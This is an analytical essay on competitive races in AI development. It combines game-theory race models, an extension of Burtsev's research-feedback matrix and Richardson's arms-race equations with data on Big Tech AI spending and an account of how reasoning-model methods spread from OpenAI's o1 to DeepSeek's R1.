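When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to full safety. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. If the other team closes the gap to 0.1, the leader lowers its safety to 0.1, making up all of the lost ground by taking more risk. As long as its lead stays above 1, the leader remains at full safety and does not react to the other team's progress.

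Teams in this model respond only by dropping precautions, not by spending more on research, so development speeds up only as much as the precautions were slowing it down.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, question the conclusion that public knowledge is more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, even the smallest lead guarantees a win. In Emery and colleagues' model, a small lead only raises the chance of winning. Developers who learn that they are close cut corners, while those who learn that they are far apart compete less. When small leads are nearly decisive, the first effect is larger and public knowledge adds danger. When chance matters more, public knowledge usually makes the race safer. They also cite earlier work by Bimpikis and colleagues in which developers who don't know how far behind they are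 work harder than those who do.

As in the two-stage race, a published benchmark score should raise every developer's effort if it shows that the field is close, but if it shows one developer far ahead, it should reduce the others' effort.

What a firm knows about its rival also affects whether it stops. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms advance at a constant speed and choose only when to stop for good. Once the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends after a limited advance. If detection is slow, stopping first is unattractive because the rival keeps going for a long time before it finds out, and racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. Faster detection also has a drawback, because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Both firms also race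 to disaster, even though both would rather not, if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop.

A race model from RAND similarly suggests that incentives will favour speeding up until coordination mechanisms exist that are built on common knowledge of the risks. But better information may not help at every stage. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable.

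### Adding the effort response to Burtsev's matrix

In all but the simplest of these models, a developer's choices depend on its rivals, whereas Burtsev takes effort as given. The following new derivation shows how strongly a response to a rival's progress acts as feedback.

Suppose that the effort of the leader (developer 1), r₁, is proportional to e^(b·x₂), where x₂ is the research ability of the follower (developer 2) and b measures how strongly the leader reacts to it. When x₂ rises by 0.1, meaning the follower's costs for research tasks have fallen by about 10%, the leader's effort rises by roughly 10b percent.

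Now give the two developers small head starts, h₁ and h₂, as in the single-developer case. Leaving out the delays, the leader's head start changes at the rate

v × [ −σh₁ + g₁₁h₁ + (g₁₂ + b)h₂ ]

where v is the leader's speed, σ its hardening rate, g₁₁ its internal feedback and g₁₂ what it learns from the follower, both before division by σ. The effort response b simply adds to the transfer g₁₂. Dividing by σ gives the entry in the matrix:

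K₁₂ = (g₁₂ + b)/σ

The earlier example of one-way transfer had rows (0.9, 0) and (0.5, 0.7) and a network reproduction number of 0.9. If the leader's effort response adds a return entry of 0.1, the leader's row becomes (0.9, 0.1) and the number rises to about 1.05, just as it did when the leader learned from the follower. With a hardening rate of 2, an entry of 0.1 requires b = 0.2, which means the leader raises its effort by 2% whenever the follower's costs fall by 10%.

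The pair reaches the threshold with a response of only about 1.2%. If research has diminishing returns, developers would need to increase their spending by somewhat more than that. In Gan's model, quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of research, so a 1.2% faster pace would take about 2.4% more computing power, which is still a very small reaction.

But barely crossing the threshold has little practical effect. With a network reproduction number of 1.05, the pair's head start would take well over a century to double at the initial pace of Burtsev's runs.

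The calculation also assumes that the leader reacts to the follower's ability and ignores its own. Leaders in the race models react to the gap between the two, so a leader reduces its effort when it makes progress itself, which weakens its internal feedback. With a response of 0.1 to the gap, the leader's row is (0.8, 0.1), and the network reproduction number is 0.98. The response has to reach 0.15, rather than about 0.06, for the pair to cross the threshold.

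If the leader's advances discourage the follower, it makes less use of what it learns, and the 0.5 shrinks. If it fell to 0.3, with the leader's original row of (0.9, 0.1), the pair would be exactly at the threshold. If the follower's own progress gives it hope of catching up and it works harder, its 0.7 grows, which has the opposite effect.

The effort response therefore counts as feedback, but its strength depends on details that neither Burtsev nor the economists have measured. The feedback also lasts only as long as the extra effort. A leading developer that has its staff work overtime for three months after a rival's release, then returns to normal hours, adds much less to the feedback than the formula implies.

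### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, used equations of the same form to study arms races between countries. His main work on them, *Arms and Insecurity*, appeared in 1960, after his death. Let x and y be the armaments of two countries:

rate of change of x = ky − ax + g

rate of change of y = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons. The coefficients a and b (unrelated to the response above) measure how strongly each country is held back by the cost of its own weapons, and g and h measure each country's standing grievances. The race escalates without limit if kl is greater than ab.

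The threshold for two developers has the same form. The flows between them replace k and l, and the amount by which each developer's own reproduction number falls below 1 replaces the cost that restrains a country.

Grievances affect the level at which armaments settle but do not enter Richardson's condition, just as a fixed research budget does not enter Burtsev's. Suppose both countries have a reaction of 0.9, a cost of 1 and a grievance of 10. Their armaments settle at 100 each, ten times what the grievance alone would produce, so heavy armament does not prove that a race is runaway. With a reaction of 1.1, armaments would grow without limit.

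The two models differ in what each side reacts to. Richardson's countries respond to each other's armaments, which result directly from their spending. AI developers might likewise respond to a rival's spending on chips, whatever the rival achieves with it. Suppose each developer raises its effort by 0.5% for every 1% increase by the other. If one first adds 10% for its own reasons, it ends up 13.3% above its starting point and the other ends up 6.7% above. Both work faster, but neither's effort depends on AI ability, so the matrix K stays the same. Only a response to a rival's capability, or to spending that itself grows with capability, strengthens the loop that Burtsev describes.

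So competition strengthens the feedback in AI research if developers react to each other's models, but only speeds research up if they match each other's budgets. A release often comes with news of the rival's spending, so when a company raises its budget afterward, the timing doesn't show whether it is reacting to the model, the spending, or both.

### Money, chips and staff run out

The most obvious objection to the derivation is that a developer cannot keep raising its effort forever in response to a rival's progress, because its budget, chips and qualified staff are limited. As the developer nears its limits, b falls towards zero and the extra entry in the matrix disappears.

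How soon this happens depends on the strength of the response. A leader with b = 0.2 would raise its effort by only 22% while its follower advanced by one unit, which in Burtsev's model is the distance from today's ability to the limit of the research paradigm. Most companies could probably manage that increase, so a response this weak may never reach its limit, but it would also have little effect.

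If the leader responds strongly, raising its effort by about 20% for every 10% fall in the follower's costs (b = 2), the entry is 1.0 and the network reproduction number is about 1.5. But the leader has doubled its effort by the time the follower has advanced by 0.35, well short of the 0.5 that stands for AGI, and quadrupled it by 0.7, before ASI at 0.8. A stronger response therefore runs out sooner, though the progress made before then may be enough to bring AGI and ASI forward by years.

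In Gan's model, labs devote more of their computing power to research as the number of competitors grows, up to a limit. With two labs, each devotes 11% to research, and the dangerous period lasts 27.7 months. With three, the share is 50% and the period lasts 18 months. With four, the share is 95%, which is all that remains after a fixed 5% for safety, so a fifth lab cannot raise it. Going from 50% to 95% shortens the period by only 3.4 months, because of diminishing returns and because a slower lab reaches each stage later, when it has more chips.

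Developers also compete for the same inputs. If the world's supply of chips is fixed for the next year, every chip the leader buys in response to a rival is one that somebody else doesn't get. One company's effort rises while another's falls, so research across the field hardly speeds up unless the chips come from outside it. Developers could still speed up research by moving computing power away from safety or from serving customers, as they do in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where total computing power is fixed, but they can run out of computing power to move.

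Another reply is that the effort response doesn't fit a common definition of self-sustaining acceleration. Economists who study AI's effect on research often call acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without growing inputs from outside, as in Cunningham and colleagues' basic condition. The effort response works by adding staff and chips, which are outside inputs.

The stricter definition is useful in practice because it distinguishes two cases that have the same matrix but call for different policies. Suppose governments froze every developer's research budget in the example with the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.7). If the 0.1 came from the leader's effort response, the network reproduction number would fall back to 0.9. If it came from ideas the leader picked up from the follower, the number would stay at 1.05 and the freeze would not stop the amplification.

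The wider definition is more useful for predicting dates. A forecaster who leaves out the effort response because it needs outside money will predict too late a date for AGI as long as investors keep supplying it. The network reproduction number is worth calculating both with and without the effort response.

### Whether racing makes opponents race

Developers may react to what they believe their rivals intend, as well as to what those rivals can do or spend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. The opponents have reason to fear that it will gain a decisive advantage, and they may wrongly conclude that mutual restraint is impossible. The belief that a race is inevitable can then become self-fulfilling.

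Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the view, held by those who favour racing, that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and restraint while the other side races 0, so racing is the better choice whatever the opponent does. They lower the value of mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers. They also lower racing alone to 3, because the leader may not get far enough ahead to dominate. A rival might steal the leader's models, copy them through distillation or sabotage its data centres.

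They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy on these numbers, which is true only in a narrow sense. If the opponent holds back, racing and restraint are both worth 3, but if the opponent races, racing is worth 1 and restraint 0. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a country that takes its opponent's behaviour as given should still race. The authors don't want readers to put much weight on the exact figures, but the argument clearly needs its other half, the claim that one side's choice affects the other's.

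The same numbers determine how large that effect has to be. Let p be the probability that the opponent races if one's own country holds back, and q the probability if it races. Restraint is worth 3(1 − p) and racing is worth 3 − 2q, so restraint is better when p is less than two thirds of q. If racing is certain to provoke the opponent, restraint is better when it leaves more than a one-in-three chance that the opponent also holds back. If the opponent would race half the time even when provoked, restraint has to lower the probability of its racing to below one third.

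Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not estimate either probability, but they offer evidence that no true race to AGI was under way when they wrote in July 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and between countries, and many frontier models had open weights. If nobody was racing yet, it was not certain that an opponent would decide to race.

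They also accept that holding back may not be enough alone, and recommend international cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence to make an opponent's restraint more likely. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests, according to UChicago Harris, that a government could also influence rivals by sponsoring an AI project that puts safety before speed, which would encourage private competitors to be more cautious. This added competitor would slow the others down, whereas another ordinary entrant in the same model speeds them up.

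## The spending race since 2022

Companies have greatly increased their spending on AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects, mainly data centres and their equipment, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. This was 84% more than a year earlier. The four expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Their combined capital spending with Oracle has grown by an average of 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*.

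Computing power has grown faster than spending because chips keep improving. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Somala, a researcher at the same group, estimates that a dollar spent on chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 implies that spending on chips grew about 68% a year. So slightly more than half of the recent growth in computing power comes from bigger budgets and the rest from better chips.

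Only part of this money goes to research. Silicon Canals cites an estimate by the credit analysts CreditSights that about 75% of the largest companies' capital spending in 2026 would go to AI infrastructure. The leading developers probably get less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and they use some of it to serve customers.

Their research effort may still have grown faster than the totals, since Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. They can't do so for long. Suppose the leading developers used 20% of the world's total and quadrupled their computing power every year, while the total grew 2.6-fold, the latest annual figure in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. They would be using all of it in less than four years. After that, a developer could grow faster than the supply of chips only by taking share from another.

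### Reactions to rivals, and to customers

Google's response to ChatGPT is the best-known case of a company reacting to a rival's release. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, that April. Capital spending at Alphabet, Google's parent company, barely rose that year, from $31.5 billion in 2022 to $32.3 billion, but reached $52.5 billion in 2024, according to its annual reports.

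The flat total for 2023 probably understates the reaction. Sales of computing power surged that year, so companies must have bought AI chips partly with money they would otherwise have spent on offices, warehouses and ordinary servers.

It is hard to say how much of this was rivalry, because Google learned from ChatGPT both that OpenAI had got ahead and that the public wanted chatbots. Even a company with no competitors would have had reason to act on that demand.

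The response to R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025, comes closer to separating the two motives. Many investors took R1 as evidence that good models needed fewer chips than they had thought, and on January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. If expected demand for chips alone determined budgets, some companies might have cut their spending plans. Instead, Alphabet announced in early February that it would spend about $75 billion in 2025.

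But there is little sign that R1 raised budgets either. Microsoft had announced $80 billion for AI data centres before R1 came out, and Meta announced up to $65 billion four days after, too soon for R1 to have been the main reason. Companies could also have kept to their plans without considering DeepSeek, since cheaper models may attract so much extra use that demand for chips rises.

In the clearest reaction to R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that having a new competitor was invigorating and that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. OpenAI released o3-mini later that week, although it had already promised the model for around the end of January. An earlier public release doesn't necessarily shorten the feedback delay, because a developer's own researchers can use a model before customers do.

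Executives' explanations fit both motives. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, has said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Silicon Canals reads this as competitive logic, and it may be, but a monopolist that expected to turn customers away for lack of chips could have said the same. Amazon's management talks mostly about customers, and told investors in October 2026 that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counts each company's mentions of superintelligence when it presents its results, and found none for Amazon or Google.

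There is good evidence that the demand is real. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the units of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. When Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

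But current income can't explain the scale of the spending. Poleg reports in *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue* that capital spending at the five largest companies has grown more than twice as fast as their revenue since 2021. Murugaboopathy (2026) reports in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* that their operating cash flow rose 29% in the first nine months of 2026, while their capital spending doubled. Spending exceeded operating cash flow for the first time in records going back to 2011. In the third quarter, Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion, but it spent $75.9 billion and borrowed more than the difference.

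These companies are therefore betting on profits they haven't yet earned. A company without rivals might make the same bet, but it could spend more slowly because its customers would have nowhere else to go. Competition probably affects the speed of spending more than the eventual total. There is no good estimate of what a single company would have spent by now, so any figure for the share due to competition would be a guess.

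### Why doubled effort doesn't double progress

Whatever the reason for the extra money, research speeds up by less than the money grows. A standard equation from growth economics, which Cunningham and colleagues use as their starting point, is

speed of progress = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is research effort. A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer can reach the same ability with half the computing power. The exponent β reflects how quickly progress gets harder, and λ reflects how well extra effort adds to existing effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort multiplies the speed of progress by 1.41, and doubling the speed takes four times the effort. Burtsev's equation makes speed proportional to effort, as if λ were 1. If λ is 0.5, a doubling of a developer's spending should count in that model as a 41% increase in effort.

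Some of the extra effort also goes into keeping up the old pace on harder problems. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year. On those figures, tripling the inputs each year has kept the rate of progress steady but has not increased it.

This limits the effect of a one-off increase in effort. Suppose effort would have tripled every year anyway, and competition permanently doubles its level. Each developer then has the staff and chips it would otherwise have had 7.6 months later. Research speeds up for a while, then returns to its earlier rate of improvement, at most 7.6 months ahead of the old schedule. This limit is the same for any λ, and it still applies when AI helps with research, provided the reproduction number stays below 1. If the reproduction number is above 1, the head start keeps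 growing.

A race has a larger effect if it raises the annual growth rate of effort. If each doubling of effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency, as in the same calibration, a 100-fold improvement takes 6.6 years when effort doubles every year and 5.0 years when effort grows 2.5-fold every year.

Both calculations assume that researchers can always put more effort to some use. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is a limit to how much effort they can use at any moment. A robot factory cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it has, because they have to build and test one improvement before starting the next. In AI research, some calculations in each training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only better technology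 makes a single run shorter. Researchers also need to avoid repeating each other's work and to combine their results, which gets harder as their numbers grow.

Trammell therefore treats effective effort as the smaller of the raw effort available and the amount that existing tools can coordinate. If a company's tools can coordinate 10,000 AI agents, paying for another 10,000 adds nothing until the tools improve. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers and equipment has usually limited research more than coordination has. That could change once AI does the research, because the number of AI agents may grow much faster than the capacity to coordinate them.

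If coordination improves as quickly as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts of an intelligence explosion are unaffected. If it falls somewhat behind, the explosion still happens but takes longer, and if it falls far enough behind, automation makes growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how quickly coordination improves, and suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping. Until someone measures this, nobody can tell how close the leading developers are to the point where more spending would add almost no speed.

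### Three laboratories or one

Separate developers waste effort in a further way, since each has to discover for itself what its rivals already know. An invented example gives a sense of the loss. Suppose there are 1,000 promising ideas, and each of three laboratories has the resources to test 300 of them, chosen at random:

| Arrangement | Experiments run | Different ideas tested | Results available to each laboratory |
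|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory alone | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Three that keep results secret | 900 | 657 | 300 |
| Three that publish results afterwards | 900 | 657 | 657 |
| One merged project | 900 | 900 | 900 |

Of the three laboratories' 900 experiments, 243 (27%) repeat a test that another laboratory has already run. If the laboratories all agreed on which ideas looked best, they would test the same 300 and waste two thirds of their experiments. Secrecy does even more harm here than duplication. If the laboratories keep their results secret, adding the second and third triples the spending on research, but none learns more than it would have alone.

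A single project would therefore be faster with the same budget, but it might get less if rivalry had been driving up spending. It would still be faster than the secretive laboratories with anything over a third of their combined spending, but it would need more than 73% to stay ahead of the laboratories that publish. In Gan's model, following a common rule stretched an 18-month period to 69 months and cut research by far more than either threshold allows, so a merged project that was equally cautious would be slower than the competing laboratories.

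The example also leaves out some advantages of having several developers. One of three independent attempts may succeed by luck. A very large project is more likely to reach Trammell's ceiling, and if the merged project could organise only 600 experiments, it would learn less than the laboratories that publish. Trammell also notes that copies of one AI model share the same biases, and suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein could have. Competing companies train different models, so their mistakes presumably overlap less than those of a single project running a million copies of one model.

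AI models that do research could also change the comparison because, unlike human researchers, they presumably won't leave to found competitors and take ideas with them. Trammell mentions growth models in which preventing such departures would help technology advance tremendously. It would also close one channel through which discoveries now pass between developers.

Merging projects has the opposite effect on the feedback loop from the kind of competition Burtsev describes. Everyone in a merged project can build on everyone else's gains, so transfer is as strong as it can be, and the reproduction number could rise even as total effort fell.

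### When spending becomes feedback

This section has so far treated the money as coming from outside the feedback loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues make research funding part of the loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They model an economy with several kinds of research, where progress in one field makes research in the others more productive. Better technology also raises output, which pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

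In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that software research is fully automated, along with 5% of the tasks in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Nobody has fully automated software research, so the six years shouldn't be counted from today. The result is interesting because other sectors need so little automation once software research is automated.

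The economic loop also works for a single company, and figures from Cunningham and colleagues can be used to estimate how much its revenue would have to rise as its models improve. They put the research loop at about 0.6 of the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration, so the loops through money have to supply the other 0.4. They also estimate that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If the company spends all its extra income on training chips, and its training compute grows in proportion to its revenue, acceleration becomes self-sustaining once each additional point raises revenue by about 6%. Counting the data and experiment chips that the income could also buy would lower that figure, while higher chip prices would raise it.

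One way to test whether spending is part of the feedback is to ask whether it would continue if AI stopped improving. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, and it would presumably have to honour many of them even if its next model were a disappointment. That spending no longer depends on further progress, although earlier progress may have prompted it. By contrast, if a developer has to show investors a better model to get its next round of funding, its budget depends directly on its research results, so the money strengthens the feedback.

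Feedback through money is also slower than feedback through software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a leading model takes about three months. Putting a new chip design into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. A company that raises money today can buy existing chips, but if every developer does so at once, they have to wait for the factories. Strong financial feedback might therefore bring ASI much sooner if the gap between AGI and ASI is years, but it might have little time to take effect if the gap is only months.

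### What competition does to the money

Competition can weaken this loop by lowering prices. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026. A developer with a better model therefore has only a few months to charge a premium before customers can get something similar for much less. If every developer improves at the same rate, most of the benefit may go to customers, leaving developers less money to build the next model.

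But a company that improves faster than its rivals can also take their customers. Suppose two developers each have a research loop of 0.6 and learn nothing from each other. Each point a developer gains on the index raises its revenue by 5%, and each point its rival gains lowers that revenue by 2%. When both improve together, each one's revenue rises by only 3% per point. Using the same conversion as before, the combined strength of the research and money loops is then about 0.8, so shared gains fade away. But when one developer pulls ahead, each point it adds raises its own revenue by 5% and lowers its rival's by 2%, so the loop for the gap between them has a strength of about 1.06 and a small lead slowly grows.

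Competition for customers could therefore push the leader's own progress past the threshold while making the pair's combined gains fade. Burtsev's matrix cannot represent this, because its entries are all zero or positive, so one developer's success never takes anything from another. The leader's progress may matter more than the pair's for the date of AGI, since only one developer has to reach it.

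Investors can strengthen the loop in a way that customers can't. After seeing an impressive model from one company, they may decide that the whole industry will be valuable and fund its competitors too. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand their computing power so quickly because of funding as well as revenue. When investors back several developers for this reason, one developer's gain raises the others' effort even if prices are falling and no technical knowledge has leaked.

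Developers also help each other by buying from the same suppliers. Large orders pay for the next generation of chips, which Nvidia also sells to the buyer's competitors. Burtsev's measure of research ability excludes cheaper chips, so they raise rivals' effort without counting as a transfer of research knowledge. This effect is part of the feedback only if better AI led to the orders.

Investors may be losing enthusiasm, at least for the largest companies. These companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their results for the third quarter of 2026, according to the Ukrainian site Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Alphabet's shares fell by 13%. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only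 16% wanted companies to spend more, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Customers were more confident. None of the 180 senior technology executives at large American companies whom PYMNTS surveyed between May and July planned to cut their AI budget.

If investors did pull back, developers would have to rely on revenue, which would shrink the financial loop. Even if investors didn't, the amounts involved may weaken the loop. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that building computing power even faster would require dramatic economic changes. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Developers who want to respond to a rival's next model may therefore be unable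 to get the chips or a place to put them.

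## How reasoning models spread between developers

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, in which it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. OpenAI announced the first one, o1, on September 12, 2024, but kept its method secret. A little over four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on many published tests. Spending explains little of how DeepSeek caught up, since it spent less than $300,000 on the computing power that turned its existing model into R1. DeepSeek must have either gained knowledge from outside or found the method itself.

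### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described the general approach behind its o1 model as large-scale reinforcement learning, training in which a model makes many attempts and the successful ones become more likely. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Two graphs showed o1's accuracy rising steadily with more training and with more time to think about each question. Competitors therefore learned that more reinforcement learning or more thinking time would help.

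OpenAI did not publish o1's learning algorithm, its training problems, how attempts were scored or the model's size. It also hid the raw chains of thought and showed users a summary instead. Its reasons included user experience, "competitive advantage" and a wish to monitor the model's unaltered thoughts. Willison noted in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers still had to pay for the hidden text. Hiding the chains of thought also kept rivals from training their own models on them.

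### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released a smaller preview of R1 in November 2024, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they trained the full model. They began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which started from DeepSeek's existing V3 base model and learned to reason only by trial and error:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. The questions came from mathematics, coding, science and logic, and had answers that a program could check.
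2. The program rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for following the required format.
3. The training algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average for its group of 16.
4. It then adjusted the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so training needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

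DeepSeek calls this algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The standard alternative, PPO, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO avoids the second model by using the group's average score.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its chains of thought grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had given it examples of people checking their work.

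R1-Zero was hard to read, and it sometimes switched between Chinese and English in the middle of a thought. DeepSeek made R1 more usable in four stages:

1. It trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, which R1-Zero had drafted and which people and V3 had rewritten.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model solve a large number of problems, kept about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained on all of them.
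4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

Older DeepSeek models helped throughout. V2.5 wrote programs that generated tests for coding problems, and V3 judged some of the answers. This is literal internal feedback, since one model's output became training material for the next, but the paper gives no estimate of how much time it saved.

R1's main results, next to those of the December 2024 version of o1, were:

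| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 was about level with o1 in mathematics and programming and behind it in science and factual recall. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty using o1 from mainland China, so the test conditions may have differed. Both models are long out of date.

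The reinforcement learning and the extra training data for R1 cost about $294,000 at chip rental prices. DeepSeek had already spent about $6 million on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The $294,000 also excludes the team's preparatory experiments on other chips.

### How the advance may have travelled

The announcement of o1 was itself useful information for other developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because developers put more effort into copying a breakthrough once they know it is possible. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the technique in about two weeks.

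A rival's announcement can make a developer's research more productive even if it includes no technical details. In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and needs a month to test each. On average, it will find the right one after 5.5 months. If a rival's announcement reveals which idea works, the developer needs only one month. This is transfer, because its research on this problem has become more than five times as productive. If the developer also moves staff from other projects to work on the idea, that part is an effort response. The two happen together, and we can't separate them using the release dates of the copies.

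Many of DeepSeek's methods came from published research. GRPO is a modification of PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, when the company was much more open. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that DeepSeek had new ideas and "built them on top of other people's work", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. By December 2024, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) had laid out a roadmap for reproducing o1. DeepSeek still could not learn from the literature which methods to use. Guo and colleagues also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning and a search method inspired by the game-playing program AlphaGo, but neither of these well-known methods worked well enough at scale.

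DeepSeek may also have found the central idea independently. Its researchers had published GRPO, and used it for mathematics, months before OpenAI announced o1. They later applied the training method to a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, too early to have been trained on o1's output. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the method works without copying o1, but it does not show that DeepSeek would have tried the method on its largest model, or tried it as soon, if OpenAI had not announced o1.

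There is reason to expect several developers to make this discovery at about the same time. In DeepSeek's early experiments, the same kind of training did little for smaller models and worked only once the team moved to larger ones (Alibaba's small model, a mathematics specialist, was an exception). If reinforcement learning works only when the underlying model is good enough, developers with similar models will find within months of each other that it works, whether or not they share anything.

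OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, or training on their outputs, but AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) noted that neither OpenAI nor President Trump's AI adviser, who repeated the charge, had disclosed specific evidence. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers from those models. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the open-model hosting company Hugging Face, couldn't rule out copying, but told Scientific American that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested DeepSeek hadn't needed it.

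A model can learn to reason from another model's outputs when they are available. DeepSeek trained one mid-sized Alibaba model by reinforcement learning and another of the same size on R1's written solutions. The second did much better on every test. OpenAI therefore closed off, or at least narrowed, what could have been the fastest route for reasoning ability to spread to other developers when it hid o1's chains of thought.

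Staff moving between developers is the route with the least evidence in this case. Epoch AI points out that researchers move in both directions between the best-funded laboratories and the others, and that Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. Nobody has publicly identified an OpenAI employee who took the method to DeepSeek. The revised R1 paper marks five contributors as having left DeepSeek, none of them among the 18 core contributors.

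The announcement, older publications and DeepSeek's own work seem enough to explain R1, though distillation may have helped. Rivalry probably contributed to the announcement, because a company competing for customers and investors has to advertise a breakthrough soon after making it. Even if the company hides the method, its competitors learn what is possible.

DeepSeek also matched o1 in about four months, compared with the one-year delay in Burtsev's global scenario. It would have needed more time, though, to use the result to make its own research more productive. This is only one advance, and it was unusually easy to copy, so others may take longer to spread.

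### Whether anything flowed back

A follower's success does not bring AGI closer if the leader reaches AGI first and learns nothing from the follower. One-way transfer also leaves the network reproduction number unchanged, but in the earlier two-developer example, a return flow of just over 0.06 was enough to cross the threshold. It could therefore matter even if American developers learned only a little from DeepSeek.

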